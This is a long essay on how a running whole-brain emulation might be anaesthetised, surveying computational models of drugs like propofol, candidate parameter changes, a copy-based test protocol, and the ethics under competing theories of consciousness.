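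An alpha rhythm could help to block incoming signals. *Biophysical Model*, a review of propofol simulations, describes earlier work by Ching and colleagues, who suggested that synchronous rhythms in the cortex prevent it from responding to outside stimuli. That would disconnect a patient from her surroundings but would not necessarily stop her dreaming.

### More detail gives more settings to change

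Researchers can imitate a drug's action only if their model represents what the drug acts on. According to *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, models of anaesthesia range from Ising models, whose units have only two states, to models that include particular receptors.

*Hysteresis in anesthesia and recovery* (Su, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes an abstract model, a network of nodes in five layers, that represents the anaesthetic by the proportion of connections that have failed. This gives an operator a single setting, which can't distinguish propofol from ketamine, or either drug from physical damage. The team used the model to explain hysteresis, the dependence on recent history that other researchers attribute to neural inertia. In two mice, the EEG-like signal showed more suppression at 1.5% isoflurane when the concentration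 was being lowered from 2.5% than when it was being raised. The model reproduced a difference of this kind, but partly because the team gave it different rules for breaking and restoring connections. Still, the mouse results suggest that returning a setting to its old value may not immediately return the brain to its old state.

*From Systems Biology to Dynamical Neuropharmacology*, by Érdi, Kiss and colleagues, puts a detailed model of the GABA-A receptor into a small network of inhibitory neurons. The model receptor moves between several states, including desensitised ones in which it temporarily stops responding to GABA. The paper cites work by Baker and colleagues that used this kind of receptor model to explain why propofol and midazolam have different effects. Propofol changes desensitisation, especially its slower steps. The two drugs could look identical in a model that represented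 inhibition only by its decay time.

Simulating a new drug sometimes requires adding a setting to the model. Psilocybin, for example, acts on a serotonin receptor and reduces the leak of potassium from neurons. According to Destexhe, researchers simulated it by adding this leak as an adjustable setting to the same kind of whole-brain model. Reducing the leak made the simulated activity stronger and more complex.

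Bossard and colleagues describe three larger simulations that are closer to what people usually imagine as brain emulation. One is Shiu and colleagues' model of the fruit-fly brain, which has about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and is based on FlyWire, a map of the brain's wiring. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose voltage drifts back towards a resting level and which fires when that voltage reaches a threshold. An operator could crudely imitate propofol by strengthening all the inhibitory connections. But neurons of this type have no H-current to weaken and no NMDA receptors to block, so most anaesthetic drugs would have no specific target in the model.

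BAAIWorm simulates the circuit that links the senses of the worm *C. elegans* to its movements, along with a body and its surroundings. Its neurons are biophysically detailed, so an operator can change individual membrane currents as well as synapses. It may therefore offer more molecular targets than the fly model, despite having far fewer neurons. But a worm has no cortex or thalamus, so the model can't test whether a drug breaks the loops between them.

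The human-hemisphere models contain millions of neurons and billions of synapses, with layered columns of cortex and long-range connections based on brain scans. Most of their extra detail is anatomical. An operator could strengthen inhibition in a single layer or region, whereas the 68-region model allows this only for regions. To imitate ketamine, even a model of this size would need NMDA receptors that an operator could block separately from AMPA receptors.

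| Model | What an operator could change | Main gaps for simulating anaesthetics |
|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues' layered network | Proportion of failed connections | No neurons, synapses or receptors |
| Sacha and colleagues' 68-region cortex | Inhibitory decay, excitatory decay, adaptation | AMPA and NMDA combined; no H-current or thalamus |
| Soplata and colleagues' thalamus | GABA-A strength and decay, H-current, background excitation | Cortical slow waves imposed from outside |
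| Fruit-fly brain | Strength of connections, firing threshold, leak | No separate ion channels or receptor types |
| BAAIWorm | Individual membrane currents and synapses | No cortex or thalamus |
| Human hemisphere | Inhibition by layer or region | Mainly anatomical detail; no thalamus |

Detailed models also take a lot of computing to run. One model of a human hemisphere needs around 200 core-hours to simulate ten seconds of activity. A biophysically detailed model of part of a rat's cortex takes about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes. Sacha and colleagues ran 240 simulations for their PCI comparison alone, which would be a serious undertaking with models like these.

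## What an anaesthetic for an emulated brain would have to switch off

Simulated propofol can turn the waking-like activity of a model cortex into slow waves, but few people would think the model feels anything in either state. It would be harder to dismiss the possibility that an emulation that behaved like a particular person or animal has experiences. Before damaging or repairing such an emulation while it ran, an operator would have to choose which settings to change to anaesthetise it, then find out whether the change had stopped its experience.

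### Virtual painkillers and the principle of analogy

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a principle of analogy for the treatment of virtual animals in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). Emulations "should be treated as the corresponding animal system absent countervailing evidence", as quoted in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*. On this principle, a laboratory that has to anaesthetise a rat before cutting into it would have to do something equivalent for the rat's emulation.

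The principle is a precaution, so it doesn't require proof that software can suffer. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes Sandberg's advice to "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties" as the original.

When Ars Technica asked him what the countervailing evidence might be, he gave two examples. The emulation's internal electrical activity might look unlike the real animal's, which would suggest a poor copy. Or it might resemble an epileptic seizure, in which case the emulation probably wouldn't be conscious, although he found this more worrying because the software would be closer to a real brain. A neurologist might look for much the same things in a living animal. Under the principle, the difficulties of anaesthesia therefore apply to emulations too, including the difficulty of telling whether a patient on propofol is dreaming.

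Sandberg suggests preventing suffering with virtual painkillers, which he told Ars Technica could be far better than real ones because "you literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain". A second option, reported in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, is to build the emulation without pain systems. In a talk that Gizmodo covered, Sandberg also said he wanted future scientists to give their virtual mice a good quality of life.

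Both options are forms of analgesia and would leave the rat awake. Ars Technica points out that they assume pain is an animal's only source of suffering.

Linssen and Koene (2025) suggest in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that operators could switch a running emulation between sets of configuration parameters, much as people now take drugs to improve their thinking. This is the closest this literature comes to an anaesthetic that works by changing an emulation's parameters. Nobody appears to have published a set that would make an emulation unconscious, so any candidate would have to be inferred from studies of patients, volunteers and laboratory animals. We would also have to assume that a faithful emulation would have experiences.

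### Seven candidate switches

| What the operator changes | Nearest clinical state | Experience that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Motor output: signals to the virtual muscles go to zero | A neuromuscular blocker on its own | All of it |
| Memory writing: synapses stop changing strength | A talkative patient on midazolam | All of it, though soon forgotten |
| Sensory input: signals from the virtual eyes, ears and skin go to zero | Dreaming | Dreams, thoughts, fear |
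| Pain and affect pathways: damage signals go to zero, or the circuits that make them unpleasant fall silent | An epidural; morphine | Everything except pain, or except minding it |
| Arousal drive: brainstem cells that rouse the cortex fall silent | Dexmedetomidine sedation | Dreams |
| Long-range feedback and dendritic coupling: signals from higher areas lose their effect | Propofol or isoflurane | Possibly fragments within one region, or feeling that arises below the cortex |
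| Simulation clock: the computer stops working out the next moment | None; a flat EEG comes closest | None during a pause |

### Movement, memory and the senses

Cutting the motor output is the easiest change to make, but it does nothing to reduce experience. It might even increase it, if Pandit is right that missing feedback from movement rouses a paralysed brain. Unlike an anaesthetist with a patient, an operator could test this by cutting the output while feeding back the sensations that each movement would have caused. On Pandit's theory, an emulation given this false feedback should be harder to rouse than one paralysed without it.

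To stop the emulation from forming new memories, the operator would freeze its synaptic strengths, either in the hippocampus alone or everywhere. Activity that circulates for a few seconds could still hold a telephone number or the start of a sentence, so the emulation could converse normally and forget the conversation soon afterwards. Some emulations might lack lasting memory from the start. The model cortex of Sacha and colleagues has fixed synapses, and a larger model with the same simplification could never report a pain from an hour earlier, however vivid it had been.

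Switching off the senses needs more care because a brain depends on its body. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a dispute about whether an emulation needs a close copy of its original body or only a working loop of sensory input and motor output. On either view, the operator can close the input where the virtual body meets the brain. That would keep out the surgeon's voice, but the cortex and thalamus could go on exciting each other as they do in a dream. It also wouldn't rule out pain, since people who have lost a limb often feel pain in the missing limb.

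With all three of these switches off, an emulation would lie still, not respond to commands and remember nothing. An operator who relied on the usual outward signs would conclude that the anaesthetic had worked. But the emulation could still be fully awake in silence and darkness, like the patient in the British audit who described being alive only in the head.

### Pain and distress

An operator could interrupt pain at several points. Removing damage signals before they reach the brain would act like an epidural. Silencing the circuits that make pain unpleasant might let the emulation feel pain without minding it, as morphine can do for patients. Leaving out the pain system would make the emulation resemble people born unable to feel pain. According to Nautilus, work on such people inspired the biologist Kevin Esvelt to create mice that are insensitive to physical pain.

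None of these changes would prevent panic or the feeling of suffocation, both of which patients have remembered from operations. Finding the right circuits would also be hard, because many of the brain regions that respond to pain also have other functions. An emulation built without a pain system would be useless for testing painkillers, and the omission might also affect its fears, habits and memories, making it a less accurate copy.

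A pain block still makes sense as a backup. If the main anaesthetic failed, the emulation would be awake but not in agony. However, its protests would also be weaker, so the operator might take longer to notice the failure.

### Arousal, feedback and dendrites

The last two changes to the brain itself are better candidates because they alter what supports experience rather than only blocking its causes or effects. Lowering the arousal drive needs the fewest edits. In rodents, inhibiting about 1,900 brainstem neurons produced a state that looks like general anaesthesia. With a complete map of the emulation's cells, an operator could silence only the corresponding neurons and release them all at the same instant. However, dexmedetomidine also lowers arousal, and most volunteers woken from it described an experience.

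Weakening long-range feedback or uncoupling the apical dendrites comes closer to what propofol and isoflurane do to the cortex. In patients these effects occur together with longer inhibition, slow waves and a weaker thalamic relay. An operator could separate them in an emulation, for example by applying every known effect of isoflurane and then restoring only the coupling between the apical dendrites and the cell bodies. If the emulation woke, this would considerably support Suzuki and Aru's theory that this coupling is the switch for consciousness. If it stayed unresponsive, this would count against the theory, provided the emulation reproduced the dendrites properly.

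That proviso could easily fail. A detailed model of one neuron may divide it into thousands of electrical compartments, and modellers merge these to save computing time. Linssen and Koene note that there are no well-established rules for how many are enough. A model neuron with very few compartments might lack a separate apical dendrite to uncouple but still fire correctly whenever the emulation is awake, so tests of ordinary behaviour would not reveal the omission.

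A better test would compare how the person and the emulation respond to the same anaesthetic. Before the scan, doctors could record the person's EEG as propofol took effect. The operator would later simulate propofol at comparable doses in the emulation and look for the same slow waves and frontal alpha rhythm. A mismatch would mean that the emulation lacks something the drug acts on, so an anaesthetic based on human evidence might not affect it in the same way.

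Even a successful match might not abolish experience. Weak frontal feedback also occurs under ketamine, which lets people dream, and breaking the cortex into parts that no longer influence one another might leave some experience in those parts. Reducing Suffering's *What are suffering subroutines* discusses whether processes within a brain could be conscious without the person knowing about them. Some philosophers rule this out by definition, because they count the ability to report or act on a mental state as part of what makes it conscious. For anyone who rejects that definition, the whole emulation's failure to report or respond is weaker evidence about whether its parts are conscious.

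### Stopping and slowing the clock

Pausing the simulation is the only method that should stop experience on almost any functionalist view, since nothing happens in the emulated brain during the pause. The emulation would resume mid-thought and notice only that the clocks had jumped. If the procedure only edits stored data, such as deleting a simulated tumour, the operator can pause, edit and resume without any other anaesthetic.

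Pausing an emulation doesn't help when a procedure needs the brain to run, such as adjusting a circuit while watching it respond or testing how an injury spreads. Pausing it for too long is also ethically awkward, and Ars Technica reports that Sandberg's list of problems includes perpetual hibernation.

Slowing an emulation down would not anaesthetise it. Linssen and Koene point out that, given enough computing power, an emulation could run at almost any speed relative to the outside world. If its experience follows simulated time, an hour of pain at a thousandth of normal speed would take six weeks to compute and would still feel like an hour. Speeding it up matters more, because any lapse in anaesthesia would last longer for the emulation. At a million times normal speed, which Ars Technica mentions as a possibility, a lapse of one second for the operator would last more than eleven days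 for the emulation.

### Restoring a saved state

An operator has another way to make sure that an emulation remembers nothing. She can save its state, operate on it for an hour while it is awake, then delete the result and restart the saved copy. The restored emulation will sincerely say that it felt nothing.

A drugged patient may keep fragments or implicit memories, but the restored emulation has no trace of the missing hour, because every synapse is exactly as it was at nine. It would give the same answers whether that hour had contained agony, a pleasant dream or nothing. Its lack of memory is therefore no evidence about whether there was an experience, and neither is the result of any other test done on it afterwards.

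Cutting an emulation's motor output and later restoring it to an earlier saved state would have the same effects as Dennett's curare and amnestic, without the drugs. In Live Science, Sandberg imagines an emulation that risks its life, dies and is restored from a backup without its latest memories. He thinks such partial deaths may be less bad than ordinary ones. That may be true of the death, but restoring the backup doesn't make any suffering beforehand less bad. Live Science also describes it as an open question whether a human emulation could ethically volunteer for painful and even lethal experiments, knowing that a backup would replace it.

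Unless the operator had recorded the emulation's activity during the missing hour, an investigator could find out what happened only by replaying the hour from the saved state with the same inputs and random numbers. The replay would repeat every event in the emulated brain, so if the emulation suffered the first time, it would presumably suffer again.

It also matters who keeps the recording. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the computer could erase or change an emulation's mental states. Chomanski wants human emulations to be able to pay competing protection agencies to watch over them. But a restored emulation doesn't know it has anything to complain about, so an agency would have to monitor the procedure as it happened or hold a copy of the record that the operator couldn't alter.

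### A protocol for checking a candidate

*The Mousing Problem (2026)*, an unreviewed preprint, argues that digital suffering has become a matter for measurement now that the company Eon Systems has demonstrated a fly-brain emulation connected to a simulated body. An emulation's activity is easy to measure, but doctors have recorded the EEG for about a century and still disagree about which patterns show that a patient feels nothing.

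The best available approach is to adapt the tests that researchers use on people. Suppose an operator has a candidate that lengthens inhibition, weakens long-range feedback and uncouples the apical dendrites. She could test it on a human emulation as follows:

1. Save the waking emulation and set that state aside. Apply the candidate to a copy in a quiet virtual room, and do nothing unpleasant to it.
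2. Leave the copy's hearing on, keep one hand connected and let its synapses go on storing memories.
3. Once every simulated minute for an hour, save the copy's state, then speak a command and a question with a known answer. Watch the hand and the motor cortex.
4. From each saved state, run short branches with and without a simulated pulse to the cortex, and score the complexity of the response.
5. If neither check finds signs of experience, start one more branch from each saved state, restore the waking settings and immediately ask what it experienced just before.
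6. Only if these reports are also blank, repeat the test with a mild stimulus that would hurt a waking emulation.

The order matters. An early sign of experience ends the test before anyone inflicts pain, and before the operator has created sixty woken copies.

The **open hand** test is the isolated forearm technique without a cuff. The operator can see every motor neuron, so she could detect an attempt to squeeze that was too weak to move the fingers. She could also leave the whole motor pathway at its waking settings, whereas in a patient the anaesthetic reaches the motor cortex even when a cuff protects the hand. A correct answer to a question would be strong evidence, at least for a functionalist, that the candidate anaesthetic had failed.

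Silence would be much weaker evidence than a response, as it is in a patient. Keeping the motor cortex awake could also change the rest of the brain, since its signals would still reach other regions. The operator would then be testing a slightly different anaesthetic from the one she meant to use.

A patient's state may change during the minutes it takes to measure one PCI score. With an emulation, the operator can instead start 150 pairs of runs from the same saved moment, deliver a simulated pulse to one run in each pair, and subtract the activity of the other. Linssen and Koene also suggest measuring the complexity of an emulated network's response to stimulation, though as a check on how faithful the copy is.

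She would still need many pairs, because brain-like networks amplify small differences. A pulsed branch may soon differ from its twin almost everywhere, and this alone could give a single pair a high score. Averaging across pairs will remove most of this effect if each pair receives different random background input.

False low scores are also possible. Linssen and Koene warn that overly large time steps in a simulation can make neurons fire together when they shouldn't. Synchronised neurons produce simple responses, so the score might fall because of this numerical error rather than the anaesthetic. Repeating some of the pulses with a time step half as long would reveal the error, but would take about twice as much computation.

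The usual cutoff of 0.31 can't be applied directly to an emulation, because researchers derived it from brain activity they estimated from 60 scalp electrodes. The operator would have to simulate those electrodes or find a new cutoff from the emulation's own waking and sleeping states. Either way, she would still face the calibration problem. If she designs the anaesthetic by searching for settings that lower the score, she may also find settings that simplify the response to a pulse without affecting experience.

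Waking a copy leaves the anaesthetised emulation undisturbed, so the operator can sample every minute of the procedure. She needs copies from different moments to get new evidence about how often experience occurs. Copies woken in the same way from the same saved moment all have the same past, so even a hundred answers from them would show, at best, how reliably the emulation reports that past.

If copies from 60 different moments all reported nothing, and the moments were independent, then experiences that a woken copy would report probably occurred less than 5% of the time. The 95% upper limit is

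1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If waking destroyed half of all reports, the limit would double to about 10%. Neighbouring minutes are probably not fully independent, which would raise the limit further. The calculation does not cover experiences that no copy could report.

Leaving memory writing on is hard because longer inhibition may itself stop synapses from strengthening, as etomidate does through alpha-5 receptors in mice. The operator could exempt those receptors from the change, but the candidate anaesthetic might block memory in other ways. She could partly check for this by letting a waking copy hear an unusual word, applying the candidate for a second, restoring the waking settings and asking for the word. If the copy had forgotten it, switching the anaesthetic on and off was enough to erase memories of recent experience, and the blank reports from the main test would be little evidence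 that experience had stopped.

Waking the copy also changes the state the operator is trying to assess. Voltages and adaptation currents take time to recover after the settings return to normal, and the copy might have a short dream during that time, which would make its report of a dream a false alarm. The operator could limit this by asking within a second or two and by comparing fast and slow awakenings from the same moment. Dreams reported only after slow awakenings probably arose during waking, but if both kinds produced dreams, she should assume that the candidate doesn't stop experience.

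The three checks don't fail independently. A wordless, fragmentary experience that is forgotten as it happens would produce no squeeze, no report, and perhaps only a simple response to a pulse, so all three checks could miss it. If each check missed a fifth of experiences, all three together could therefore miss more than the 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or under 1%, that independent failures would give.

An emulated mouse can't answer the questions. At best, it could learn to press a lever to report that something happened. Chomanski suspects that consciousness would be even harder to establish in animal emulations than in human ones. For mice, the operator would depend mostly on the pulses and on the assumption that an anaesthetic that works in human emulations also works in mouse emulations.

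### The cost to the copies

If the candidate anaesthetic fails, the test creates experience. Sixty saved moments with 150 pairs of branches each come to 18,000 branches, which at 0.3 seconds apiece add up to an hour and a half of simulated brain activity. Nobody knows whether a branch that short can contain a pain.

The woken copies raise a more serious problem, because each would be a person with the original's memories and plans, and some in the later rounds might wake remembering pain. MercatorNet quotes Sandberg's view that if we may not pull the plug on a human being, we may not do so to the corresponding emulation. By that standard, the operator couldn't delete the copies after getting their answers, and would have sixty people to look after for every hour of testing.

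The original could agree to all this before the test begins, but it isn't clear that its agreement would bind the copies, who might feel differently on learning which one they were. Live Science reports that Sandberg raised a similar question about whether a contract still applies to both parties after one signatory becomes two. The operator can reduce the problem by waking fewer copies, but this weakens the evidence. With ten blank reports instead of sixty, the upper limit rises from about 5% to 26%.

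### Whether the hardware matters

The checks would be pointless if software can't have experiences. Functionalists think it can, because they hold that mental states depend on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what the parts are made of. Chomanski quotes Tyler Bancroft's argument that we have to consider that a simulated brain might be conscious, because brain cells obey the laws of physics, mathematics can describe them as precisely as we like, and computers can solve the equations. These premises show only that a simulation could behave like the brain. A perfectly simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, so concluding that the simulation would also have experiences requires functionalism.

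Functionalists often defend that step by imagining that surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job, so her behaviour never changes. If her experience faded along the way, she would still insist that it hadn't, and no particular replacement would seem to explain the loss. That result is odd but not impossible, and some theories of consciousness accept it.

If functionalism is right, a change to an emulation's settings could be a real anaesthetic, provided it stopped the right process. That process would be long-range broadcasting according to global workspace theory, or local feedback loops according to recurrent processing theory.

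According to integrated information theory, experience depends on the physical causes and effects within a system, and running the same program isn't enough to reproduce them. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) apply the theory to pairs of small systems made of on-off units, where one system is a simple stored-program computer that simulates the other exactly. They conclude that the two can do the same things without having the same experience, and that a digital computer could perhaps simulate a person's neurons without reproducing what the person feels.

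On this theory, an emulation's settings don't affect whether the ordinary computer running it has experience. The processor fetches instructions and changes stored numbers in much the same way whether the numbers represent a waking cortex or an anaesthetised one. If the machine has any experience of its own, simulated propofol wouldn't remove it.

An awake emulation should score about as high on the pulse test as its original, yet according to Findlay and colleagues it might have none of the original's experience. Giulio Tononi, a co-author of their paper, also helped to develop PCI, the index the test uses. But PCI was meant for a physical brain that receives a physical pulse. Someone who accepts the theory has no reason to trust the same score from a simulated pulse in a simulated cortex.

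Another objection is biological naturalism, the claim that consciousness needs a living, organic substrate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* attributes this view to Anil Seth, who argues for it in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Eric Mandelbaum also objects that experience might depend on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. As Chomanski explains it, an emulation would then have to copy the brain at a much finer level than supporters of emulation expect.

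No test on the emulation can settle this dispute. Sandberg told Live Science that we may need to build a human emulation and ask it whether it is conscious and in pain. But a faithful emulation of someone who would say yes will also say yes, whichever theory is true. Its answers can help us compare anaesthetics if we already accept that it has experiences, but they give opponents of functionalism little reason to change their minds.

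### Caution under each view

A functionalist should treat the emulation as a patient, pausing the simulation whenever the procedure allows it and otherwise switching off several functions at once, with pain blocked as a backup. Memory writing should stay on, at least until the anaesthetic has a long record of success, because the emulation can report a failure afterwards only if it remembers it. Amnesia may spare a surgical patient some distress after the anaesthetic fails, but an operator who routinely restored the emulation to a state saved before the procedure would never learn of such failures.

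Someone convinced of integrated information theory or biological naturalism would see no need to anaesthetise an emulation on an ordinary computer, and might even recommend such computers for experiments that would be cruel in an animal. The two theories differ over neuromorphic chips, whose physical circuits imitate neurons and their connections. Under integrated information theory, such a chip could support experience if its physical organisation were right, and changing its connections might then work as an anaesthetic. An operator who accepted that theory would have to reconsider the need for an anaesthetic when moving an emulation from ordinary servers to such chips. A biological naturalist would still see no need for one, as long as the chips weren't alive.

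Most people aren't certain of any of these theories. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three books on the moral status of animals and machines, stresses how little anyone knows about which entities are conscious or how to test for it. If someone who is 90% sure that software feels nothing puts 100 emulations through an hour each of what would be severe pain, the expected total is still ten hours of severe pain. That gives her reason to change some settings first, which takes very little effort by comparison.

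Caution can also do harm, especially to animals. Some people hope emulations will replace laboratory animals, and strict rules might delay this. If software can't suffer, each year of delay would prolong the pain of living mice without benefiting emulated ones. Sandberg's principle limits this harm, because it requires laboratories to do for an emulated mouse only what they must already do for a living one. Waking sixty copies for every hour of anaesthesia would go well beyond that, and would make sense only for an anaesthetic that many emulations were going to use.

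Stopping experience might not remove every objection to a procedure. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, lists arguments for and against the idea that a being without subjective experience could have welfare. If a person's life can go badly in ways she never feels, such as when someone secretly rewrites her values while she is unconscious, then the emulation would need to consent before the procedure, even with an effective anaesthetic.
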